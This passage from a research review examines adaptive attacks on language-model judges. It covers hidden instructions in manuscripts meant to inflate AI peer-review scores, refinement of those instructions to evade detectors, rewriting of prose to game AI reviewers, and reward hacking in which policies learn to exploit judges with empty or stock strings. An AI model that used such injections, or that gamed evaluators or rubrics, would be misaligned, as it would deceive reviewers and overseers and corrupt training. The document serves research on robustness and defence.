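To measure how much adapting helps an attacker, a test should compare an adaptive attack with the best fixed attack, using the same judge, items and attacker's goal. Such tests are rare. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works on language-model judges and security and selected 45, some of which only use judges as security tools.

Zheng and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of adaptation, because they add a searched prefix to the same fixed text. The gains were 10 percentage points for GPT-4 and more than 90 for the Llama judges. Maloyan also uses the same judges and tasks for both kinds of attack, and finds changes between −2 and +6 points. Shi and colleagues use the same judges too, but they measure their large gain against one handwritten sentence, and it might be smaller against a better fixed attack.

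Differences in access to the judge may explain part of this range. Zheng and colleagues' search used the judge's probabilities, and Shi and colleagues' used its weights. Maloyan's search had neither and also had to keep its text similar to the original. So the larger gains are a better guide to the risk for an open-weight judge than for one that returns only a score.

Gao's tests on the HarmBench classifier also compare fixed and adaptive attacks on one judge, but the suffix search used 30 cases that the classifier had labeled harmful with high confidence, not the full set. The comparison between that classifier and the language-model judges used fixed attacks, as did Eiras and colleagues' tests of style changes, so neither measures the effect of adapting the attack.

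Li and colleagues' main test runs fixed attacks and searches against the same judges, but some of the searches never received feedback from those judges. The test shows that the combined template is a strong fixed attack and that several searches were weak at the budgets allowed, but it cannot show how often a search starting from that template would succeed.

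## What happens when authors adapt to an AI paper reviewer?

Authors can get nearly full marks from some AI reviewers by hiding instructions in a paper and refining them with feedback. Rewriting only the visible prose can raise a score by about one point out of ten. There is little evidence so far that either method has changed a real acceptance decision.

### Hidden instructions in public manuscripts

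In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2026) searched for the reported phrases and found 18 such manuscripts, with the instructions hidden in white text or microscopic type. Ten had instructions to write a positive review, three had instructions to recommend acceptance, and two had both. The other three had an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

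The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses new ones, and authors can put an instruction in the version they submit for review and delete it before posting the paper publicly. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers or in published, peer-reviewed papers.

Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap doesn't need to help the author. An instruction to review a different paper would expose the reviewer just as well, but all 18 manuscripts contained requests for favourable treatment. Many of these requests had nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors copied the text from one another. These were static attacks, and nothing suggests the authors had tested them first.

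### Refining the hidden text

Zhou and colleagues took one hidden text of each type from these manuscripts and measured how much refining the texts adds to their effect. They sampled 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and had five models review them on the conference's scale of 1 to 10. In their feedback-driven attack, a language model revises the hidden text after each review until the paper gets a 10 or three rounds have passed.

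The table shows mean scores. The "combined" text orders a positive review and also tells the model to recommend acceptance.

| Reviewer | No attack | Order for a positive review | Same order, refined | Best fixed text | Combined text, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 9.75 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 7.73 | 9.94 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.76 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
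| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 8.55 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 9.73 | 9.61 | 9.95 |

The simple order slightly lowered Gemini's mean score, so a tester who tried nothing else might have called the reviewer robust. Refining that order added 2.8 points. Compared with the best fixed text, however, refinement gained only 0.9 points for Gemini and almost nothing for GPT-5.

GPT-5 was most vulnerable to the detailed outline, which the researchers never used as a starting point for refinement. It was much less responsive to blunt commands. The text recommending acceptance raised its mean score by 0.82 points on its own, but adding an order to ignore previous instructions reduced the gain to 0.20. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 was trained to recognise such orders.

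The scoring also favoured the refined attacks. The researchers averaged three reviews for each fixed text, but for each refined text they took the highest score from any round and then averaged over three trials. Suppose a reviewer gives the same paper a 6 half the time and an 8 half the time. Its average score is 7, but the highest of three scores averages 7.75 even if the attack never improves.

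Chance cannot explain most of Gemini's rise, because its mean had already reached 9.18 after one round of refinement. Chance could explain more of GPT-5's rise, which was only 0.25 to 0.43 points per round. The researchers could have separated the effect of refinement from chance by also submitting the unchanged text three times and recording its highest score.

### Practising on a different reviewer

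To measure transfer between reviewers, Zhou and colleagues took the best refined text from each of three models and tried it on all three.

| Reviewer | No attack | Text refined on Gemini | Text refined on DeepSeek | Text refined on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.03 | 10.00 | 8.82 | 9.12 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.84 | 10.00 | 9.78 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.77 | 5.88 | 7.96 |

The text refined on DeepSeek barely affected GPT-5. DeepSeek had given the starting text nearly full marks, so the search stopped after 1.1 rounds on average and produced short, direct commands. An author who practises on an easy target may never learn what works on a harder one. Attacks written by Gemini often told the model to act as an enthusiastic reviewer who champions the paper, and these transferred better.

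GPT-5's score of 7.96 against its own refined text is a point higher than any fixed text achieved. Refinement therefore probably produced a stronger attack on GPT-5, although the averages in the first table hardly show it.

### Evading the detector

Zhou and colleagues also tested a defence, with DeepSeek-Chat as the reviewer. A single prompt tells the reviewer to look for manipulative instructions, warns it not to obey them, and then asks for a score. They tried a fixed attack and a defence-aware attack against this defence. For the defence-aware attack, they told a language model that the reviewer could detect attacks and asked it to write text for each paper to escape detection, but gave it no feedback.

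| Result for 100 papers | Fixed attack | Defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 99 | 24 |
| Mean score (7.06 with no attack) | 7.27 | 8.11 |
| Papers more than 1.5 points above their original score | 25 | 30 |
| Papers more than 1.5 points below their original score | 17 | 1 |

When authors adapted their attacks, the model detected far fewer of them, but the number of clearly inflated papers rose by only five. Even with fixed attacks, detection had not reliably protected the score. The model missed only one fixed attack, so in at least 24 of the 25 papers those attacks inflated, it reported the attack and still gave a high mark.

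The defence-aware texts were also less persuasive. Of the 76 that escaped detection, 51 did not raise the score by more than 1.5 points. The attacker may have sacrificed some persuasiveness to avoid detection, as happened when Ma and colleagues' optimiser prioritised getting past a filter.

The mean of 7.27 under the fixed attack looks close to normal partly because the defence left some papers with inflated scores and marked others too harshly, and these errors cancelled out. Under the defence-aware attack, almost all the harsh marks disappeared. Returning those 16 papers to their original scores would alone raise the mean by at least 0.24 points, more than a quarter of the total increase. Some of the large changes in both directions may also be ordinary variation, because the conference's scale jumps from 6 to 8 and from 8 to 10.

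The damage from the defence-aware attack depends on how the conference responds when it detects an attack. If it uses the defended score, the defence-aware attack raises the number of clearly inflated papers from 25 to 30. If it rejects every paper with a detected attack, the number rises from at most 1 to 25. A rejection policy would also need a low rate of false alarms on honest papers, and Zhou and colleagues do not report that rate.

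They then built a better defence in which one model looks for instructions and deletes any it finds, and a second model scores the cleaned paper. When the detector's prompt also told it to act as a conference reviewer, it caught 97% of the fixed attacks. Only three papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their original score, and none scored more than 1.5 points below it.

They did not test this version against a defence-aware attack. It might do worse than the first defence, because any instruction the detector misses reaches the second model, which reviews the paper without any warning about manipulation.

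### Raising scores without instructions

Software can detect hidden text by comparing the words it extracts from a PDF with the words visible on the page, and conferences such as ICLR and CVPR treat hidden instructions as misconduct. An author who rewrites the visible prose instead avoids both problems.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested this on recent unpublished papers. Their attacker may rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and may rephrase the methods and the analysis of results if the facts stay the same. It may not change the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

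In each of up to eight rounds, the attacker reads three AI reviews, picks out the recurring complaints and chooses from more than 20 kinds of edit. It then submits the new version for three more reviews. A separate model compares the new reviews with the original ones, and the attacker keeps the revision only if the new reviews are more favourable overall.

| Reviewer | Before | After | Papers gaining at least one point |
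|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain across the three reviewers was 1.21 points, and luck explains little of it. Repeated reviews of the same paper differed by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so keeping the highest-scoring of eight versions would add about 0.2 points at most by chance alone.

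The researchers also compared their attack with simpler methods on a smaller set of papers:

| Method | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole paper once, after one round of reviews | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Rewrite the abstract repeatedly | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Revise the whole paper repeatedly, using a fixed set of edits | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Revise the whole paper repeatedly, choosing edits to suit the reviews | 1.53 | 1.02 |

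A test that allowed only one rewrite would have measured about a quarter of the full effect. The single-rewrite method comes from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), in which Baumann, Pei and colleagues call it "paper laundering" and report a somewhat larger average gain, of 0.45 points. Repeated revision with no adversarial goal (third row) produced more than half of the full gain. Authors could therefore get much of the benefit without intending to deceive anyone, by asking a chatbot for reviews and revising until the reviews improve.

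Polishing the prose did little. The attacker kept 28% of the revisions that did this, compared with 31% of all revisions, 49% of those that repositioned the paper against earlier work, and 45% of those that expanded the discussion. Each revision combined several edits, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any single edit.

The method has limits. In almost a third of rounds, the reviewer's criticisms became more severe. When a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, such as testing on only one dataset, its scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5.

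### Changing only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed even less of the text, with an attacker that rewrites only the abstract (about 3.5%). In each of five rounds, it usually tries four versions, gets six reviews of each and keeps the best version. It follows one of three strategies: reword the abstract while preserving its exact meaning, write a new abstract from a summary of the paper, or exaggerate the contribution.

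For the final test, the researchers compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the rewritten one, and counted a success only if the mean score rose by a statistically significant amount. With the best of the three strategies for each paper, the attack succeeded on about 38% of 80 rejected conference submissions. Each of the three tests allows a 5% error rate, so chance alone could produce successes on up to 15% of papers. Most of the effect is therefore probably real.

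Successful attacks raised the score by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages leave out the papers on which the attack failed, so they aren't comparable with the 1.21 points above. If those papers' scores did not change, the average gain across all papers with Gemini would be about half a point.

The attack worked on more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, but on fewer than 30% of borderline ones. It cost about $1 and took five minutes per paper. Rewritten abstracts also worked on other models and with other review prompts, though less often. On 20 longer papers from *Nature Communications*, writing a new abstract worked on four with Gemini and one with GPT.

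Repeatedly revising a paper against a language-model reviewer did not consistently improve the reviewer's assessments in one study cited in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources.

### When better presentation counts as an attack

Conferences ask reviewers to judge how well authors explain their work, so a rewritten paper may deserve its higher score. Li, Zhang and colleagues offer a formal test. Let $V(x)$ be the merit that careful human experts would see in a paper $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the AI reviewer's score. A rewritten paper $x'$ is an attack if

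$$|V(x') - V(x)| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \gg f(x)$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for ordinary disagreement between human reviewers. In other words, the AI reviewer's score rises a lot while the experts' opinion stays about the same. This is score inflation, with expert opinion as the independent measure of quality.

It is hard to establish that a revision has not changed experts' opinion of a paper. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume it hasn't, because they change only the abstract, but that may be wrong for some papers. The survey by Wang, Li and colleagues describes APRES, a revision system that improves presentation while keeping the core science fixed, and experts often preferred its versions. Some of the higher AI scores may therefore be deserved.

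In the experiments with new abstracts, marks for soundness and contribution rose more than marks for presentation. Soundness covers the methods and whether the evidence supports the claims, and a new abstract changes neither the methods nor the evidence. A clearer abstract might help a reviewer recognise sound work, but it would be odd for it to raise marks for soundness more than marks for presentation.

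In a more clear-cut case from Yang, Sha and colleagues, an AI reviewer gave a paper 3 out of 10 and criticized it for using only two datasets. The rewritten paper described the same two datasets as complementary, and the reviewer repeated that description as a strength. The score rose to 6 without any new experiments.

Some rewrites are harmful even when the data stay fixed. The attacker is allowed to tone down exaggerated claims, which makes a paper more accurate. But it can also delete admissions that the experiments are insufficient, or add minor limitations to draw attention away from serious ones. Those two edits make the work harder for both human and AI readers to judge.

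AI reviewers may encourage such edits. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled tests on ICLR 2025 submissions in which AI reviewers penalised cautious wording and gave in to confident author replies that offered no evidence. Authors who adapt to such a reviewer will learn to sound more certain than their results justify.

A useful test would therefore check that scores fall when the science gets worse and stay steady when only the presentation changes. In one such experiment, described in the survey, Dycke and Gurevych made 391 edits that broke the link between a paper's evidence and its conclusions, and 540 that left the reasoning intact. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. If a reviewer misses broken reasoning but responds to confident framing, authors have more reason to work on the framing.

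### Effects on real decisions

All of these score gains come from experiments where researchers ran the AI reviewer themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that evidence of manipulation changing official decisions "remains limited". Lin documented hidden instructions in manuscripts but did not trace their effect on any decision. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that inflated AI reviews could sway the people who make these decisions, but this is a prediction.

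The effect depends on how much authority a conference gives its AI reviewer. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, produced an AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in its main track. These reviews contained no score or recommendation, so an attack could influence the decision only through the AI's comments. Hidden instructions can change these comments too. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the combined text shortened DeepSeek's list of weaknesses by 88%.

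AI scores had more influence at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research by AI systems. Three language models reviewed each submission, and human experts then assessed the papers that scored above 4.0. Raising a paper's score from 3.8 to 4.2 could have decided whether a person looked at it.

Reviewers also use chatbots unofficially. By one estimate in the survey, AI helped to write at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024. Papers that received such a review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one, and 4.9 points higher if they were borderline. The study, which inferred AI use from the text of the reviews, suggests that an AI-assisted review can affect a paper's chances, but it did not look for manipulation by authors.

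## What happens when the attacker is a model in training?

A model trained on an evaluator's verdicts can learn to exploit the evaluator without any intent to attack. Which flaw it exploits depends on how often it already produces text that triggers the flaw and how often the evaluator accepts that text. A static test measures only how often the evaluator accepts it.

### How reinforcement learning finds a flaw

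In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy answers questions, an evaluator rewards the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that rewarded answers become more likely. Most of the studies in this section use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the policy answers each question several times. If answer $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

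where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Seven are honest but wrong, and the judge rejects them. The eighth is only the word "Solution", and the judge accepts it. That answer has an advantage of about 2.5, while each honest attempt has one of about −0.35. Training therefore makes the policy slightly more likely to write a bare "Solution", which earns more rewards, and this can repeat until most of its answers are that one word.

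A model in training is a feedback-driven attacker with a large query budget. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the judge returned 76,800 verdicts in each training run. But GRPO can reinforce only text that the policy produces.

Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but real quality stalls or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this happens when a model is optimized too far against a learned reward model. Beyond a certain point, its answers score worse on a second, "gold" reward model used as a proxy for true quality.

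### Ten strings and a retrained judge

Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when a training run failed. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They then made a fixed list of ten strings: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six openers such as "Thought process:" and "Solution" in several languages. They submitted each string as a complete answer to questions from five datasets. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted the strings 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%.

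Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7B version's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge compared only the response and the known answer, worked better. It cut the 72B model's rate on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%, though outside mathematics a judge often needs to see the question.

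Zhao and colleagues also trained a more robust judge, Master-RM, on 160,000 graded answers from an earlier verifier's training set and 20,000 opening sentences from GPT-4o-mini's solutions. They labelled the opening sentences as wrong answers, and none of them matched the ten test strings. The 7B version of Master-RM accepted the test strings 0.1% of the time on average, and it agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

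Most of that robustness was present without the added sentences. The earlier verifier, trained from the same 7B model on the 160,000 answers alone, accepted the ten strings only 1.1% of the time.

### A search for new strings

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) looked for strings that were not on any existing list. It uses beam search, which builds texts one token at a time and keeps only the most promising ones at each length.

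The search starts by giving a model a question and a cue for the last step of a solution. The program keeps the 300 tokens that the model considers most likely to come next. It extends each of them by one token, keeps the 200 most likely pairs, and continues in this way until it has five strings of seven tokens. It then places each of the roughly 690 strings in a judging prompt, as the whole response, and asks the same model for a verdict. The test is the sign of

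$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

where $z_{\text{No}}$ and $z_{\text{Yes}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two verdicts. If $F$ is negative, the judge accepts the string. The program repeats this for 50 questions and ranks the strings by how many questions they work on.

This attack is less adaptive than many in earlier sections because it uses the verdict only to select among finished strings, not to guide the search. Its advantage is that a language model might plausibly write these strings, whereas gradient searches such as GCG tend to produce gibberish that a policy would almost never sample.

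Li, Wu and Liu tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one of the new strings worked on more than 90% of questions. They also tried the strings on four specialised judges. The table compares the results on MATH with those for the list by Zhao and colleagues.

| Judge | At least one of the ten known strings works | At least one new string works |
|---|---|---|
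| Omni-Judge | 0.01% | 99.41% |
| Earlier verifier, without the added openers | 0.55% | 10.77% |
| Master-RM | 0.00% | 9.63% |
| General-Verifier | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Master-RM did only slightly better against the new strings than the verifier it was meant to improve on. The 20,000 added sentences had trained it to reject the known strings and similar ones, but gave it little protection against different ones.

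### How much of the increase comes from the search

The two columns compare ten strings with a pool of hundreds, and a larger pool can break more questions even if its strings are no better. Results for one general-purpose judge, Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, show how large the effect can be:

| Strings tried | Questions on which at least one works |
|---|---|
| The ten known strings | 68.0% |
| Best new string | 32.7% |
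| Ten best new strings | 61.5% |
| 70 best new strings | 71.0% |
| All 936 new strings | 99.85% |

With ten strings on each side, the old list did slightly better. The search's contribution on this judge was therefore a large and varied supply of strings rather than stronger ones. (The ten best were those that each worked on the most questions, so a different choice of ten might have covered more.)

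The 0.01% for Omni-Judge is also doubtful as a baseline. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space, one of the same ten strings, on 49.4% of MATH problems. The results for General-Verifier conflict in the same way, at 66.8% and 0.00%. The two tests must have differed in some important detail, such as the prompt. If the higher figure is right, Omni-Judge's rate rose from at least 49% to 99%, which is still a large increase but much smaller than one from 0.01%.

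All the strings used against the specialised judges came from searches on other models. When Li, Wu and Liu ran the search on Omni-Judge itself, it did much worse. Of the 526 strings that Omni-Judge accepted, 491 contained the correct answer to one of the test questions, and the other 35 each worked on a single question. Master-RM's 9.63% likewise measures transfer, and an attack designed for Master-RM might do better.

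Finally, each string replaced the entire response. In a second test, Li, Wu and Liu instead appended each string to a plausible sentence containing a wrong answer. Against Omni-Judge, at least one of about 830 strings worked on 58.1% of questions, averaged over the four datasets, and on 41% of questions in MATH. None worked against Master-RM on 200 questions.

Which test is more relevant depends on the attacker. A student who must hand in an essay can only add to it, but a model in training controls its whole response and can stop writing solutions altogether, as happened in the failed run by Zhao and colleagues. Because the model usually starts by writing real solutions, though, the success of a bare string does not tell us how likely the model is to learn to produce one.

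### Hardening a judge

Li, Wu and Liu used their strings to retrain three judges. Each judge trained on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the other half were bare strings, ordinary wrong answers and strings inside plausible solutions, all labelled as wrong. The researchers then tested the judges on strings from other model families, which they had kept out of the training data.

For Qwen3-30B, this reduced the share of questions on which any of these strings worked from 98.3% to 0.4%. The same method failed for Omni-Judge, where the share rose from 30.4% to 32.3%. Two kinds of string dominated the training examples, and most of the remaining failures came from a third kind that the examples didn't include. The researchers therefore sorted the strings into nine classes by form and gave each class equal weight. That reduced the share to 10.0%, compared with 15.0% when they retrained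 Omni-Judge on the ten strings from Zhao and colleagues.

More strings did not always help. With a balanced set of ten, the share of questions on which Omni-Judge was vulnerable fell to 4.0%, but with a set of 50 it was 99.9%. In the larger set, 41 of the last strings added came from just two classes. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be chance.

Like image classifiers retrained on stored examples, the hardened judges were weaker against new attacks. Repeating the search on two other models produced 3,954 new strings. At least one of these worked against Qwen3-30B on 10.3% of questions, and at least one worked against Omni-Judge on 12.3%. Part of the increase may again reflect the larger pool of strings. Running the search directly on the hardened Qwen3-30B produced 807 candidates, none of which worked, although the same search had been very successful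 before the retraining.

Li, Wu and Liu then used Qwen3-30B to train a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. They ran the training ten times with the original judge and ten times with the hardened one, and counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000.

| Result | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs on MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
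| Mean wrong answers accepted on MATH | 655 | 42 |
| Collapsed runs on GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median wrong answers accepted on GSM8K | 86 | 17 |

Hardening helped, but in three of the 20 runs with the hardened judge, the policy's responses still shrank to an average of fewer than 30 words by the end of training.

Of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted from the policy, 88% were completely empty, and only a few resembled the strings from the search. The retraining also happened to cut the number of accepted empty answers from 11,594 to 74 across the two datasets.

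### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

More accurate judges are not necessarily safer to train against. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small reasoning model to verify mathematical answers. The fine-tuned model was better at recognising correct answers, but a policy learned to exploit it in training. The original model did not have this problem in their runs, even though it too had accepted many worthless answers in static tests.

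Lyu and colleagues explain such results by combining two rates. One is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern. The other is the policy's propensity, meaning how often it produces that pattern before reinforcement learning begins. With $N$ responses per training step, they define the pattern's exposure as

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{FPR}$$

A pattern's exposure is the number of rewards it is expected to earn per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

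In one of their runs, the policy gave 256 responses per step and the judge was Qwen2.5-7B. The policy produced a lone "{" in 2.46% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time. It produced "Thought process:" in 0.66% of responses, and the judge accepted that 86% of the time. The exposures are

$$256 \times 0.0246 \times 0.69 \approx 4.3 \qquad\qquad 256 \times 0.0066 \times 0.86 \approx 1.5$$

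A static test would have picked "Thought process:" as the more serious flaw. The policy exploited "{" first, from step 40.

### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. Left alone, the policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 of them per step. In three runs without intervention, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps.

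The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with worthless strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. This let them change how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

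The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. Ten more runs tested predictions the researchers had recorded in advance. In four of these, a rule rejected one pattern, as if a developer had patched the judge. In the other six, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The table shows how often each measure identified the first pattern the policy exploited.

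| Prediction based on | Main runs with exploitation (12) | One pattern blocked (4) | Two patterns planted (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The ten further runs exaggerate the advantage of exposure because the researchers chose cases in which the measures disagreed. The main runs are a fairer comparison, although the 12 with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy. The false-positive rate was also useful for predicting which patterns a policy would exploit at all. It ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

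Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the first exploited pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold, so a pattern that earned rewards twice as fast needed about half as many steps. The fitted curve was

$$\text{step} \approx \frac{281}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

For an exposure of 4.3, this predicts onset at about step 62, with a range of 33 to 117. The actual onset was at step 40, earlier than the estimate but within the range.

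Blocking the first pattern that the policy exploited gave little protection. In the two runs that tested this, the policy exploited another pattern instead, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. A developer who patches one string may therefore gain very little time.

### Hard questions and later takeovers

The policy exploited the judges when it trained on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight tries before training, but not when it trained on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted worthless answers equally often on both.

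GRPO's comparison within each group offers an explanation. If a share $q$ of eight answers earns a reward, each rewarded answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. This gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. A worthless answer therefore changes the policy much more when it is accepted on a hard problem, because few correct answers are rewarded alongside it. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

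The same comparison explains why the first exploit does not always last. The judge accepts "{" 69% of the time, so once "{" fills most of a group, an answer must do better than 69% to have a positive advantage on average. "Thought process:" does, at 86%. In the example above, the policy began to exploit "Thought process:" at step 50 and had replaced "{" with it by step 300. Later patterns took over in six runs, and each had a higher false-positive rate than the first. Exposure measured before training predicts only the first exploit.

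These results come from one small policy, one training method and problems with whole-number answers. Planting patterns also makes them artificially common, and larger policies may find exploits outside the 14 kinds. Judges also differ in how often they accept such strings. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5%.

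### Gibberish that reward models prefer

The judges above return yes or no, but many reward models return a score learned from human preferences. Training an attacker against one can push that score far above those of good answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an attacker model trained with GRPO. After the attacker writes a response, a fixed rule swaps each token for another, which turns fluent text into gibberish. The reward model scores the gibberish, and the attacker learns from the score alone.

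The main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. An attack succeeded if the gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Attacker with a random token swap, before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Same attacker, after training | 43.8 | 100% |

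A tester who tried only random gibberish would have concluded that the reward model handled gibberish well. Against a second reward model, two versions of the attack succeeded 97.9% and 92.9% of the time, compared with 1% for random tokens.

Tests limited to shorter responses could also have missed the flaw. In another version of the attack on the main target, the first 1,792 tokens of the trained attacker's responses scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers. With 256 more tokens, the average rose above 30.

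An ordinary policy would probably not find these texts. The token swap lets the attacker reach gibberish by writing sequences it was already likely to write, whereas a normal policy would have to produce the gibberish directly. Zhang and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their result shows that the flaw exists and that an attacker can find it from scores alone, but gives little indication of how often it would spoil a normal training run.

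### Rubrics with gaps

For open-ended tasks, developers often give the evaluator a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A policy can raise this reward by misleading the judge about individual criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the judge's decisions. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge newly marked as met and measured the weighted share that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The judge and the rubrics stayed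 the same, so the rise came from changes in the policy's responses.

Many of the errors were simple. GPT-4o-mini gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion or covered the right topic without making the required claim. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share did not grow and stayed between 15% and 28%.

But a policy can also exploit the rubric itself, even if the judge applies it correctly. After a policy was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the three checking models preferred its responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's responses on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's responses were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

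Over 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training therefore gave the policy an incentive to add material but little incentive to check it. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would fix this, and their measure of overall quality comes from models that may share some of the judge's biases.

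Not every bias in a rubric judge leads to reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge by giving a bonus for a feature such as self-praise, particular words or a fixed format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478, but never did in the other two.

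Policies began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 478. This fits the account by Lyu and colleagues, because ordinary training makes features of good answers more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus.

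Developers can try to remove such flaws before training or make them harder to exploit during it. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice.

### When static tests pick the wrong judge

Li, Wu and Liu also trained policies against two of the specialised judges from their static test. In that test, at least one string had fooled Omni-Judge on 99.41% of MATH problems. Yet their 0.5B policy never learned to exploit this weakness, and training did not collapse even without hardening. Most of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge contained fragments of the hidden formatting that separates speakers in a chat, and the policy did not produce such fragments in these runs. Policies trained against Qwen3-30B sometimes wrote similar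 fragments, so a different policy might still exploit Omni-Judge.

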